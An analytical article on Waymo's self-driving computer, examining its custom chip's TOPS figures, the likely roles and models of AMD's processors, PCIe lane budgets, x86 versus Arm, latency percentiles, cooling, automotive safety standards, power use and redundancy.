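Waymo might have counted other parts of the chip, since it wrote in its post that the 1,000 TOPS serve "front-end processing" as well as neural networks. But with two chips, the GPUs and image circuits on each would have to supply at least 340 TOPS, more than twice the carTPU's rate. That seems unlikely on a 208-square-millimetre chip that uses less than 75 watts. Alternatively, "these ASICs" could include a second design, since Waymo says it is developing several custom components.

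The live account could also be wrong. If 160 TOPS were the rate for one core, the two-core chip would reach 320 TOPS. This is doubtful because ServeTheHome lists the rate next to the 64 megabytes of memory, which is the total for both cores.

Neither Waymo's post nor ServeTheHome's account settles the question. The simplest explanation is more than two chips per car, since it requires no features beyond those Waymo described. If so, SiliconANGLE's count is wrong or refers to something else, such as two boards with several chips each.

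The 1,000 TOPS are a poor basis for comparison with other companies' hardware until Waymo says how many chips and which number format the figure is based on. The Next Web reports that Bloomberg put Waymo level with Nvidia's latest self-driving systems on this measure, but objects that this compares one component of Waymo's computer with complete driving platforms.

### Whether the chip only prepares data

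The Next Web calls the ASIC "a front end" that feeds data to a separate inference engine, the hardware that runs trained neural networks. TechRepublic says the chip is "strictly" for taking in data, but also lists sensor fusion among the chip's tasks.

Waymo's chip does a large part of perception itself, so calling it a "front end" understates its role. Waymo's post is partly responsible for the confusion. It says the ASIC handles raw data before the data reaches Waymo's "core ML brain", and that the results of the ASIC's first stage feed an inference engine, but it doesn't make clear that this engine is on the same chip. The Hot Chips talk made that clear. The engine is the carTPU, which runs the camera, radar and fusion networks.

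The Next Web is right that Waymo's chip doesn't decide what the car does. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) divides the company's main AI model into three parts. The chip runs the sensor fusion encoder, which produces a list of objects and embeddings. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets the scene. A world decoder then produces the driving actions and predicts what other road users will do.

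The Sensor Fusion Processor would detect that the pedestrian is at the kerb and moving left. The decoder would estimate whether they will keep walking and choose how the car should respond. According to ServeTheHome, the vision-language model is for tasks that can tolerate more delay, so the car presumably doesn't wait for it before braking.

Waymo hasn't said which chips run the decoder or the vision-language model. Both are neural networks, so a GPU from Nvidia or another of Waymo's custom chips would suit them better than an x86 CPU. An AMD processor would fit better as the host at the other end of the PCIe link, which receives the embeddings and passes them on.

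## What general-purpose processors do in a driverless car

Waymo has described what the processors it buys do in two ways. In August, it said it paired its machine-learning hardware with CPUs, GPUs and accelerators for other work, such as orchestration, data movement and logging. In December, the companies said AMD's processors would support perception, planning and real-time control. The December tasks sound more central to driving than the August ones.

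Waymo hasn't explained the difference, but the two descriptions are probably compatible. Neural networks do the heaviest calculations in perception and planning. Ordinary code schedules those networks, supplies their data and uses their results, so a CPU can help drive the car without running a large network.

### Orchestration, data movement and logging

Orchestration means deciding which program runs, on which processor and when. Suppose the camera results showing the pedestrian at the kerb are ready, but the matching radar results are 5 milliseconds late. The software can wait, reuse the previous radar results or go ahead without any. The best choice depends on how old the previous results are and whether another sensor covers the same area. Software like this consists almost entirely of conditions, with very little arithmetic.

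Moving data also requires little calculation by the CPU. When an embedding is ready to leave Waymo's chip, software can give a transfer circuit the source, destination and length, and the circuit copies the data while the CPU does something else. Engineers call this direct memory access. AMD advertises it as a feature of its EPYC Embedded 9005 processors because it leaves the cores more time for other work.

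AMD's *Big Performance. Low Power. Small Footprint* (2026) describes another shortcut in the EPYC 8005 server processors, which lets a device connected by PCIe put data directly into a core's L2 cache. The core can read from that cache in a few nanoseconds, while a read from main memory takes roughly a hundred. If a program needs 10,000 reads from main memory, each dependent on the one before, they would take about a millisecond in total.

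Logging records what the sensors measured and what the software did, so that engineers can investigate an incident or train a better network. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, the cameras produce 6.6 gigabytes of raw data a second, or about 24 terabytes an hour. That would fill a car's drives quickly, so the software has to compress the data or discard most of it. It could, for instance, hold the last 30 seconds temporarily and save them permanently after hard braking. Orchestration also has to keep bursts of disk writes from delaying the control software, because brake commands are more urgent than log entries.

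### The CPU's share of the driving

In perception, ordinary code can track objects. If a pedestrian disappears behind a parked van for a second, the software has to decide whether the person who emerges is the same one. It compares the positions, speeds and appearance of perhaps a few hundred objects, which is a small calculation with many special cases. A neural network can do this too, and Waymo may use one. The host CPU may also process the radar and lidar data that, according to ServeTheHome, reaches it over Ethernet.

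Localisation means working out where the car is on its map. A typical program starts with a guess based on the car's last position and the rotation of its wheels. It compares the lidar's measurements with the map, shifts the guess to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. Suppose this takes 100 rounds of 50 microseconds each, or 5 milliseconds in total. Extra cores can't run the rounds in parallel, because each round starts from the result of the previous one. A core with a 25% higher clock speed could cut the total to 4 milliseconds.

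Planning is harder to assign. Waymo's main AI model generates driving actions with a neural network, which a CPU would run slowly, but a CPU could check the result. If the network generates a course to the left of the pedestrian, the software can test whether that course crosses a solid line, comes too close to a cyclist or requires more grip than a wet road provides. It can then reject the course and test another. The result of each test may determine which tests come next, so the program branches constantly.

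Control needs the least arithmetic. A simple controller multiplies the error in the car's speed by a fixed number and adds corrections for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. Even an old processor could do this 100 times a second. The difficulty is finishing every repetition on time. Mitchell writes that embedded chips remain important for "deterministic" vehicle functions, meaning those with predictable timing. But AMD's embedded x86 chips still have caches and branch prediction, which make timing less predictable, so Waymo's engineers have to design the software around the slowest cases.

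AMD's x86 processors seem most likely to serve as CPUs, and La Rocco tentatively concludes the same from Waymo's August description. An AMD chip with a built-in GPU could also run a small perception network.

### Why the large networks run elsewhere

A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, or matrices. Every step is set in advance, so the CPU's ability to handle unpredictable changes in a program's path is of little use.

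AMD's EPYC Embedded 2875 has 16 cores, a base speed of 3 GHz and a power rating of 75 watts, according to CNX Software's *Up to 16-core AMD EPYC Embedded 2005 Series Zen 5 processors* (2025). Each core can do at most 256 operations on 8-bit integers per clock tick, so the whole chip peaks at around 12 TOPS. The carTPU, which also uses up to 75 watts, reaches 160 TOPS. The comparison is rough and both figures are theoretical peaks, but a 13-fold difference is large enough to explain why Waymo wouldn't want to run its main networks on the CPU.

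The advantage can shift to the CPU when the work branches. A GPU runs threads (separate strands of a program) in groups, typically of 32, and every thread in a group has to carry out the same instruction at the same time. Suppose the software checks 32 possible courses for the car, one per thread, and eight of them need a check for cyclists, eight for traffic lights, eight for kerbs and eight for oncoming cars. The group does the four checks one after another, and three quarters of its threads are idle during each. On a CPU, each core can follow its own path through the program.

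A planner that scores thousands of very similar paths can run well on a GPU. Engineers therefore divide planning between the CPU and GPU according to how regular each part of the computation is, and readers can't tell from the word "planning" in an announcement which parts run on which processor.

### How Kodiak uses AMD's processors

Kodiak's driverless trucks, which use EPYC server processors, are a better-documented example. AMD says the processors in the seventh-generation truck handle path planning and localisation, as well as logistics and other general-purpose work that depends on timing. They also gather data from the truck's cameras, lidars and radars and prepare it for later stages. These tasks include some from both of Waymo's descriptions, which supports the view that one CPU can do both kinds of work.

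Kodiak AI says that sensor processing, localisation and path planning are sensitive to delay and "cannot easily be parallelized", or divided among many cores. This is a good argument for using a fast CPU for localisation and some kinds of planning, but a weaker one for sensor processing, because much of that work applies the same arithmetic to every pixel or radar reading. Waymo does this kind of processing on the GPUs and image circuits of its own chip.

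AMD gives the Kodiak processor's base speed as 3.15 GHz and its maximum as 4.4 GHz, 25% above the previous device. The processor provides the truck with 80 PCIe lanes. AMD doesn't name the model, but the speeds match two 48-core, 300-watt processors in its product list, the EPYC Embedded 9455 and 9455P. Processors in that series have 128 lanes when used singly, so Kodiak may have left some unconnected. The match is only suggestive, since some of AMD's other EPYC processors have the same speeds.

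The neural networks in Kodiak's new truck may run on hardware from a company other than AMD. For an earlier design, Kodiak chose Ambarella's CV3-AD685 chip to run networks for perception, sensor fusion and path planning, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Neither AMD nor Kodiak identified the chip that runs the new truck's networks.

Path planning is on the task list for both the Ambarella chip and the AMD processor. Kodiak may have moved the work from one chip to the other between designs, or each chip may do a different part of it. Chip suppliers have an incentive to mention the most impressive task their product helps with, which may also have shaped the December list for Waymo.

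Kodiak's processor is also an imperfect guide to the size of Waymo's CPU. It prepares sensor data, a job Waymo's own chip already does, which suggests Waymo could manage with fewer cores. But Kodiak runs driverless trucks in the oilfields of the Permian Basin, and a taxi in San Francisco meets far more pedestrians and cyclists, so it has more objects to track and more courses to check.

### How many PCIe lanes the computer might need

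The choice of CPU depends on its cores and on whether it can connect to all the other components. The following lane budget is an illustration and doesn't describe Waymo's actual computer. It assumes one host CPU, one GPU, two storage drives and either two or seven Waymo chips. SiliconANGLE reported two chips, and seven are needed to pass 1,000 TOPS at 160 TOPS each.

| Component | Lanes with two Waymo chips | Lanes with seven Waymo chips |
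|---|---|---|
| Waymo chips, 8 lanes each | 16 | 56 |
| GPU | 16 | 16 |
| Two storage drives, 4 lanes each | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 80 |

Ethernet adapters would probably add a few lanes to both totals. The second total matches Kodiak's 80 lanes by coincidence, since the GPU and the drives are assumptions.

Even the smaller total is more than a typical laptop or desktop processor offers, and more than the 28 lanes of AMD's compact EPYC Embedded 2005 series. Either version of the computer would therefore need a larger, server-class processor if it used full links and a single host.

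Waymo describes the computer as two independent engines, and each may have its own CPU, which would change the result. If each half had one Waymo chip, one GPU and one drive, it would need 8 + 16 + 4 = 28 lanes. An EPYC Embedded 2005 has 28 lanes, so none would be left for an Ethernet adapter. With four Waymo chips in each half, each CPU would need 52 lanes, which again points to a server-class processor.

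Waymo could also use narrower links. A PCIe device with eight lanes can usually run on fewer, at a lower speed. Two Gen5 lanes carry about 8 gigabytes a second, more than the raw output of all the cameras in the middle case. Seven Waymo chips with two lanes each, a GPU with eight and two drives with two each would need only 26 lanes. The EPYC Embedded 2005 can connect directly to up to 11 devices, so it could support these ten if it allows the lanes to be divided this way.

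Transfers take longer over fewer lanes. The 5-megabyte embedding from the earlier example would take about 0.16 milliseconds over eight lanes and 0.63 milliseconds over two. The extra half a millisecond or so might be acceptable, but it recurs with every transfer, and Waymo presumably had a reason to give its chip eight lanes. A PCIe switch, a chip that lets several devices share one link to the CPU, can also save lanes. It works well as long as the devices don't all send large amounts of data at once.

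The number of accelerators is therefore not enough to identify the CPU. A server-class processor becomes hard to avoid only if Waymo uses many accelerators, gives each a full link and connects them all directly to the same host.

### Which AMD chips could fit

AMD and Waymo haven't confirmed any of the products below. Three EPYC families, all with AMD's Zen 5 cores, cover a wide range of sizes.

| Family | Cores | Power rating | PCIe Gen5 lanes with one processor |
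|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC Embedded 2005 | 8–16 | 45–75 W | 28 |
| EPYC 8005 | 8–84 | 70–225 W | 96 |
| EPYC Embedded 9005 | 8–192 | 125–500 W | 128 |

The EPYC Embedded 2005 looks like the easiest to put in a car. AMD plans to manufacture it for ten years and says it can operate continuously for up to ten years. Its 40-millimetre-square package solders to the circuit board, which helps it withstand vibration. AMD lists robotics among its intended uses. It has only 28 lanes and at most 16 cores, and either number might be too low if a single CPU had to run the whole car.

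The EPYC Embedded 9005 would remove both limits but use much more power. AMD promises seven years of supply and plans to raise the target for each chip's working life from five years to seven. The series also supports non-transparent bridging, which lets two CPUs exchange data over PCIe and lets one continue if the other fails. This would suit Waymo's pair of independent engines, although there are other ways to connect two computers.

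The EPYC 8005 sits between the two, with 96 lanes but without the 9005's highest power ratings. AMD describes it as a server processor optimised for sites outside large data centres, and says software can move between it and the EPYC 9005 with little or no change. The 8005 is a less likely choice here because it isn't part of the embedded range, and the agreement specifically concerns embedded technologies. A smaller series, the EPYC Embedded 4005, has 6 to 16 cores and targets jobs that need low delay and predictable performance, according to All About Circuits.

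The first Ryzen AI Embedded P100 models have four to six CPU cores, a GPU and a neural processing unit (NPU) on one chip. AMD (2026) rates these models at up to 50 TOPS. The P132a, the car chip that AMD tested at 45 watts, belongs to this series. AMD's laptop chips with the same generations of CPU and GPU have 16 lanes of the older PCIe Gen4, and the P100 probably has about as many.

The P100's GPU and NPU would let one chip handle several jobs, but Waymo already has its own hardware for neural networks. Six cores also seem few for a driverless car's host processor. AMD promotes the P100 mainly for dashboards and passenger screens. It might suit the screens in a Waymo taxi, but the December announcement is about the driving system.

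The related X100 series is for robots and other autonomous machines, which is closer to Waymo's use. AMD (2026) launched it in July, and Robotics 24/7's *AAI 2026* (2026) reported that ready-made computer modules based on it would be available from the fourth quarter. A company as large as Waymo could get chips earlier, but the X100 is too new to have been the original processor in Waymo's sixth-generation cars, which began driverless service in February.

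Most of the processors on the list have the same timing problem. AMD introduced the EPYC Embedded 2005 in December 2025 and the P100 in January 2026, and engineers need well over a year to design and test a car computer. If the sixth generation already had AMD processors in February, they were probably older models. The newest chips are better candidates for a revised computer or a seventh generation.

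Temperature could rule out some candidate processors. The car industry's usual qualification standard for chips, AEC-Q100, has one grade for surroundings from −40 to 85 °C and a stricter one that goes up to 105 °C. AMD's automotive chips are the most likely to meet such a grade. Ordinary server processors are designed for air-conditioned rooms, though AMD advertises a wide thermal range for the EPYC 8005. Waymo's liquid cooling widens the choice because it can protect a chip from the worst heat.

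AMD's adaptive chips, the Xilinx designs with programmable logic, would suit tasks that need precise timing. Engineers can configure the logic to respond after a fixed number of clock ticks, which is useful for triggering all the cameras at the same instant or timestamping each lidar reading. One such chip, the Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC, also has up to four Arm cores for general software and two for real-time tasks, and AMD sells versions qualified for cars. Waymo could use such a chip beside an x86 host, but it would be a poor replacement for one because its few Arm cores are much slower than EPYC cores at running large programs.

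### Whether x86 or Arm suits the car better

By choosing x86, Waymo differs from two prominent makers of car computers. Nvidia's Drive chips and Tesla's self-driving computer both have Arm CPU cores.

The best argument for x86 is probably Waymo's existing software. In 2017, Intel said it supplied chips for general computing in Waymo's Chrysler minivans, so Waymo has likely run its driving software on x86 for years. If the car has the same kind of CPU as the data centre that runs the simulations, engineers can run the same compiled program in both, which makes it easier to reproduce a fault that appears on the road.

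A move to Arm can change results slightly. Computers round most decimal calculations, and a program built for Arm may round once where an x86 version rounds twice. The difference might appear only in the sixteenth digit, but if two courses around the pedestrian have almost identical scores, it could change which one the car chooses. Even if both courses are safe, engineers would have to find out why the car and the simulation disagreed.

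Programs that run on several cores can have a more serious problem. Suppose one core stores the pedestrian's new position and then sets a marker to show that it is ready. Another core sees the marker and reads the position. On x86, the second core sees the two changes in the order the first core made them. On Arm, it may see the marker first, so it could read the old position unless the programmer has added an instruction to enforce the order. Correctly written software works on both, but moving to Arm can expose mistakes that went unnoticed on x86 for years.

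These are stronger reasons to stay with x86 than to choose it for a new system. They are also weaker for Waymo than for a company outside Alphabet, because Google designs its own Arm data-centre CPU, Axion. Waymo could presumably run simulations on Axion and put Arm processors in the cars. Google also uses Axion as the host for its TPU 8t AI chips, which shows that an Arm host can manage very demanding AI accelerators.

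Arm also has advantages in a car. The company Arm licenses core designs, some with safety features for vehicles. For instance, two cores can run the same instructions in step while a circuit compares their results and reports any mismatch. Nvidia and Tesla put Arm cores on the same chip as their neural-network hardware, so the two can share memory instead of exchanging data over PCIe. In the earlier example, this would save about 0.16 milliseconds per embedding, which is small compared with the time the networks need.

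A processor's power use depends more on the design of its cores, their clock speed and the manufacturing process than on its instruction set. People often cite low power use as another advantage of Arm, largely because of its success in phones, but a fast Arm server chip can use hundreds of watts, while the smallest EPYC Embedded 2005 is rated at 45 watts. Waymo would have to compare specific chips running its own software.

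The design of Waymo's computer also favours a separate CPU. Nvidia's combined chips suit a customer that needs both a large GPU and CPU cores, but Waymo's own chip does much of the neural-network work, so the company mainly needs a fast host CPU with enough data lanes. AMD sells many such processors.

Arm's licensing could matter more in the long run. Waymo could put Arm cores in its own chip, much as it put small RISC-V cores in the carTPU. It has less freedom with x86 because AMD and Intel don't normally license their cores to other chip designers, although AMD does build custom chips for customers. If one of the custom components Waymo is developing had powerful CPU cores, it could take over some of the work of AMD's processors.

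## Response time, heat, electricity and backup

Any processor Waymo buys has to work in a car with no driver to take over if the processor responds late, overheats or stops. Waymo says in its August post that the computer has to be "responsive", "ruggedized" and "redundant", but it doesn't give figures for latency, power use or failure rate, so outsiders have to rely on research into other self-driving cars and on their own calculations.

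### How far the car goes before it brakes

Until the brakes respond, the car keeps travelling at its original speed. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the distance it needs to stop as

stopping distance = v² ÷ 2a + v × L

where v is the speed, a is the deceleration and L is the latency from sensor to brakes. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the car goes before braking starts. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, roughly that of hard braking on a dry road, the distances are:

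| Speed | Travel per 100 ms | Braking distance | Total with 100 ms latency | Total with 500 ms latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 1.3 m | 12.8 m | 14.2 m | 19.6 m |
| 40 mph | 1.8 m | 22.8 m | 24.6 m | 31.8 m |
| 65 mph | 2.9 m | 60.3 m | 63.2 m | 74.8 m |

A tenth of a second can determine whether a car stops in time when the gap is small, though it makes little difference on an empty motorway. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, the car stops with 80 centimetres to spare if its latency is 100 ms, but hits the pedestrian at about 11 mph if its latency is 300 ms.

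Researchers often use 100 ms as a target for response time. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, a 2018 paper by Lin, Zhang and colleagues, bases this target mainly on human reaction times. The fastest human actions take 100 to 150 ms, and drivers need around 600 ms even when they expect an interruption. The target is therefore a sensible convention, not a limit derived from crashes. Waymo hasn't said whether it uses this target.

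The delay includes both the wait for a camera frame and the processing time. A camera that takes ten frames a second may not record the pedestrian for the first 100 ms. If the computer then needs another 100 ms to process the frame, it reacts after 200 ms. Lin and colleagues therefore set a minimum frame rate as well as a maximum processing time.

Weng and Yun tested the effect of delay in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a neural network that drives from a single camera. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 92% of its routes. At 150 ms collisions rose sharply, and at 200 ms it completed at most 8%. They ran each setting only 12 times, and for the longer delays they also made the car update its commands less often, which probably accounts for part of the drop. A system designed around a longer delay might cope better. Still, the results suggest that driving can get worse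 quite suddenly once the delay passes some limit.

Real cars can be slower than that. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured an average of 522 ms from perception to decision in a full-size car running the open-source Autoware software. Passing messages between programs took 369 ms of that, longer than the driving calculations. The researchers then let the programs read sensor data from the same place in memory, without copying and converting it each time. The average fell to 290 ms, which shortens an emergency stop from 40 mph by about 4 metres. The car had an x86 server processor, so these delays are relevant to choosing a host CPU.

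### Why the average is not enough

An average can hide the delays that matter most. Engineers therefore look at percentiles. If the 99th-percentile latency is 80 ms, 99% of cycles finish within 80 ms and 1% take longer. For a computer that runs ten cycles a second, and a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 16 hours a day, the slow cycles add up as follows:

| Percentile | Slower cycles per car | Slower cycles per day across the fleet |
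|---|---|---|
| 99th | One every 10 seconds | 23 million |
| 99.9th | One every 100 seconds | 2.3 million |
| 99.99th | One every 17 minutes | 230,000 |
| 99.9999th | One every 28 hours | 2,300 |

A single slow cycle is usually harmless because, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes, the next cycle starts a tenth of a second later and will very probably be on time. But slow cycles often come in groups, which makes an on-time next cycle less likely. The same paper notes that dense traffic increases latency, so the computer is most likely to be late several times in a row on a crowded street, where a pedestrian is most likely to step out.

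Lin and colleagues ran a camera-based localisation program on a 16-core Intel server. It took 40.8 ms on average, well within the target, but 294.2 ms at the 99.99th percentile. At 30 mph, a car travels 3.4 metres in the extra 253.4 ms. On a GPU, the program took 20.3 ms on average and 54.0 ms at the 99.99th percentile.

This result is only limited evidence against AMD's processors, although Kodiak does use them for localisation. The server is old, and the program's running time varies because it searches more of the map whenever its first attempt to find the car fails. The program also spends most of its time extracting features from images, which is the kind of work Waymo's own chip does. The hardware probably matters too, because the slowest CPU cycles took about seven times the average, compared with less than three times for the slowest GPU cycles.

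*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) presents a public benchmark that scores AI hardware for cars on its 99.9th-percentile latency in driving tasks. The team, which includes an AMD engineer, chose that percentile partly because a stricter one would have required test runs of weeks instead of about a day. The benchmark is good for comparing chips, but a good score doesn't show that a chip is fast enough to drive a car safely, because the benchmark tolerates one slow cycle in every 1,000, or one every 100 seconds at ten cycles a second.

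Once planning results reliably meet the deadline, steady timing matters more than extra speed. If the control software sends a command every 50 ms, a planning result that arrives after 20 ms is no more useful than one that arrives after 45 ms, but one that arrives after 55 ms is too late for that command. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) also ranks keeping latency stable within the limit above reducing 99th-percentile latency.

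### What makes a CPU late

Unlike the main units of Waymo's carTPU, the host CPU has caches and branches, and it runs many programs at once that interfere with each other.

On many CPUs the cores share their largest cache, so a logging program on one core can push a tracking program's data out of it. If the tracking program normally needs 10 ms and now has to make 20,000 reads from main memory, each taking 90 nanoseconds longer than a read from the cache, it takes 11.8 ms.

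Interrupts cause another delay. When a network adapter or drive needs a response from the processor, it sends a signal that makes a core stop its current program and run a short piece of other code. At 10,000 interrupts a second and 5 microseconds each, the tracker loses about 0.5 ms. A burst of lidar data that quadruples the rate would increase the loss to 2 ms.

The cores also share the connection to main memory. If the tracker spends half its 10 ms moving data, and other programs take half the bandwidth it needs, those 5 ms become 10. If all three delays occur in the same cycle, the tracker takes nearly 19 ms instead of 10, even though its own code and data haven't changed.

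Some delays come from how engineers write the software. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns against dynamic memory allocation, in which a program requests memory while running. The operating system usually responds quickly, but it sometimes has to tidy up memory first, which delays the program. The paper also warns that logging everything can disturb the driving software, and logging is one of the jobs that the processors Waymo buys help with.

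### How engineers limit the delays

Engineers traditionally calculate a worst-case execution time, the longest a program could ever take. For a modern CPU, this figure can be too high to be useful. A program that makes a million memory reads might finish in 10 ms because nearly all of them hit the cache. If the engineer assumes every read goes to main memory at 100 nanoseconds, the reads alone take 100 ms, and the car needs a processor ten times as fast for a case that will practically never occur.

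Measuring the program and adding a safety margin gives a more realistic figure, but the tests may have missed the worst combination of events. In *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yano and Azumi (2026) survey these problems and discuss probabilistic limits as an alternative. An engineer might show that a program exceeds 25 ms no more than once in a billion cycles. But some of the variation isn't random. A street with 300 pedestrians always takes longer to process than one with three. Yano and Azumi suggest calculating that part from the scene and using probabilities only for the rest.

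Engineers can also reduce the variation by reserving some cores for driving, sending interrupts to the others, allocating all memory before the car sets off and restricting how fast the logger may write. A reserved core sits idle when its program has nothing to do, so a buyer like Waymo may want many more cores than the average workload requires.

When the computer falls behind, it should discard old data. If frames arrive every 100 ms and each takes 110 ms to process, a program that works through them in order falls another half a second behind every 50 frames. Software by He and Shi avoids this by overwriting an old frame as soon as a new one is ready.

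No method prevents every late result, so the car also needs a safe response when one is coming. Yano and Azumi describe an emergency stop in Autoware, with copies of the necessary programs on the main computer and on a second one. The switch to the emergency stop is hard to time. If the deadline is 100 ms and perception normally finishes within 60 ms, checking at 95 ms leaves hardly any time to react, while checking at 61 ms would make the car brake for trivial delays. Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash.

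### Heat and vibration

A processor that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to avoid damage, so poor cooling makes the car react more slowly. A task that normally takes 80 ms takes 100 ms if the clock speed falls by 20%.

Waymo cools the computer with liquid, which can reach 60 °C in cars standing in the Phoenix summer sun, according to ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips keynote. A chip's temperature is roughly the coolant temperature plus the chip's power multiplied by its thermal resistance, the number of degrees it warms per watt. With an assumed resistance of 0.3 degrees per watt, Waymo's 75-watt chip would reach about 83 °C. A 300-watt server processor with a larger cold plate, at 0.1 degrees per watt, would reach 90 °C. Many processors slow down at around 95 or 100 °C, so the margin is small. With coolant at 30 °C, the same server processor would run at 60 °C.

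However, a radiator can cool 60 °C liquid in 45 °C desert air with just a fan and a pump, because the liquid is hotter than the air. Keeping the liquid at 30 °C in that air would require refrigeration. Lin and colleagues assumed that the computer would sit in the passenger cabin and rely on air conditioning, which uses about 77 watts to remove 100 watts of heat. Waymo can avoid most of that electricity use when it cools the computer through a radiator.

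SiliconANGLE reports that the computer shares the car battery's cooling system. Lithium-ion cells age quickly at 60 °C, so the computer's coolant probably runs in a separate loop on the hottest days. Waymo mentions only the vehicle's liquid cooling in its post.

A car also shakes its electronics, with vibrations of up to 15 g (15 times the acceleration of gravity) and shocks of 50 to 500 g, according to Lin and colleagues. The shaking loosens connectors and cracks solder joints, particularly joints already strained by heating and cooling. The strain arises because a chip and its circuit board expand by different amounts when they warm up. For a package 45 millimetres square, like that of Waymo's chip, a mismatch of five parts per million per degree and a swing of 80 degrees would move the corner joints by only about 13 micrometres, but this would happen every time the car heats up and cools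 down.

### What the car industry's standards cover

AEC-Q100 is a set of stress tests for individual chips from the Automotive Electronics Council, an industry group. Chipmakers keep samples at high temperature for about 1,000 hours, move them repeatedly between hot and cold, and expose them to humidity and static electricity. A typical test uses 77 chips from each of three production batches, and all 231 have to survive. Such a test would probably reveal a widespread weakness but could miss a rare fault. A design in which 1% of chips failed under the test conditions would still pass about one time in ten. The council doesn't issue certificates, so a buyer relies on the chipmaker's own results.

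The tests also don't quite suit a taxi. A private car driven for an hour a day runs for about 5,500 hours in 15 years. A driverless taxi that runs 16 hours a day passes that total in its first year, so its computer is used more like a server. AMD plans for some of its embedded chips to run continuously for ten years, which may matter as much to Waymo as the chips' temperature ratings.

ISO 26262 is a standard for functional safety, which means preventing harm when electronics malfunction. It covers how a company designs, tests and documents a system, including what the system does after a fault. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. A driverless car has no driver to control it, which raises the ratings. At the strictest level, random hardware faults should prevent a car from meeting a given safety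 goal, such as braking when necessary, fewer than ten times in a billion hours of operation. At that limit, 4,000 cars running 16 hours a day would have about one such failure every four years, and 20,000 cars would have slightly more than one a year.

Meeting both standards doesn't show that a car drives well. A processor can pass every test and work correctly while running software that misidentifies a pedestrian as a post. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

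ISO 26262 gives engineers a way to use processors that chipmakers didn't design for cars. They can meet a strict requirement with two parts that each meet a weaker one, as long as they show that the parts are independent. Engineers could apply this rule to a computer with two halves, although proving that the halves are independent is difficult.

### How much electricity the computer uses

Waymo doesn't publish the power consumption of its computer. Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026) notes that it sits in the boot and runs off the car's battery, which in a Jaguar I-Pace holds 90 kilowatt-hours. Over a 16-hour day, the computer would use:

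| Average power | Energy in 16 hours | Share of a 90 kWh battery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kW | 8 kWh | 9% |
| 1 kW | 16 kWh | 18% |
| 2 kW | 32 kWh | 36% |

Waymo's actual power use could be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800 watts. Two of its own chips at 75 watts each, two small AMD processors at 75 watts each and a 200-watt GPU add up to 500 watts. Eight of the same Waymo chips, two 300-watt server processors and two 300-watt GPUs would need 1,800 watts. Both totals use maximum ratings, and chips seldom run at their maximum all day.

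Published estimates vary just as widely. *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification* (2019) found figures from a few hundred watts to several thousand. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) estimated more than 1,000 watts for a 500-watt Nvidia computer, rated at 320 TOPS, plus sensors and other equipment. Chips have improved since then. The Nvidia computer delivered 0.64 TOPS per watt, and Waymo's chip delivers at least 2.1. The comparison favours Waymo because its figure is for a chip alone, while Nvidia's is for a whole computer.

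More recent measurements are rare. In *From Smarter to Hungrier*, Peltonen (2026) measured a small Nvidia computer, a lidar and three camera units, which together used 108 watts. The lidar used more power than the computer, but the computer was only reading and saving data, not running neural networks. For robotaxis, Peltonen had to rely on non-academic estimates of 800 to 1,000 watts for computing alone.

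Peltonen's calculation that an extra kilowatt raises an electric car's energy use by about 5% is right for a motorway but much too low for a city taxi. A car that needs 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres drives 100 kilometres in an hour at motorway speed, and the computer adds 1 kilowatt-hour. At an average of 25 kilometres an hour, including stops, the same trip takes four hours and the computer adds 4 kilowatt-hours, or 20%. Lin and colleagues estimated that a computer using only GPUs could cut an electric car's range by up to 12%, but their design had a separate set of processors for each of eight cameras.

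At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, running a 1-kilowatt computer for 16 hours a day costs $2.40. The charging time may matter more to a taxi company, since those 16 kilowatt-hours take about 19 minutes at 50 kilowatts, long enough for a short ride. Using a 75-watt CPU instead of a 300-watt one would save 3.6 kilowatt-hours a day, or about four minutes of charging. Waymo would probably accept the extra four minutes for a processor that misses fewer deadlines.

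The environmental effect is also small at Waymo's present size. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2023), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, modelled the emissions of computers in a worldwide fleet. The US National Science Foundation's summary of the work gives the example of a billion cars, each driving for an hour a day with an 840-watt computer. The computers' emissions would roughly match those of all the world's data centres at the time. The computers would use about 307 terawatt-hours a year. Even 20,000 Waymo cars with 1-kilowatt computers would use 0.04% of that.

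### Two engines

Waymo's computer has "two independent engines" that normally work as one unit "running full parallel workloads", and either can take over from the other. The Next Web calls this redundancy the most interesting of Waymo's three requirements, because the hardware has to provide the backup that a driver would provide in an ordinary car.

Waymo's wording could mean that the two halves do the same work or that they divide it. If they do the same work, either can continue alone when the other fails, but the computer uses roughly twice the electricity. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* estimated almost 2,000 watts for a duplicated system. If they divide the work and one fails, the other has to drop some tasks, and the car may have to slow down or pull over.

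In either case, the second half must already be running. If it took 30 seconds to start, a car at 30 mph would travel 400 metres without control. If each half sends the other a signal every 10 ms, and three missing signals count as a failure, the working half can take over after about 30 ms, in which time the car travels 40 centimetres.

A half that keeps running but sends wrong commands is more dangerous than one that stops completely, because when two computers send different commands, a vote can't determine which is right. Aircraft often carry three computers for this reason. With two, each half needs ways to detect its own faults, such as memory that corrects flipped bits and programs that check whether a command is physically plausible.

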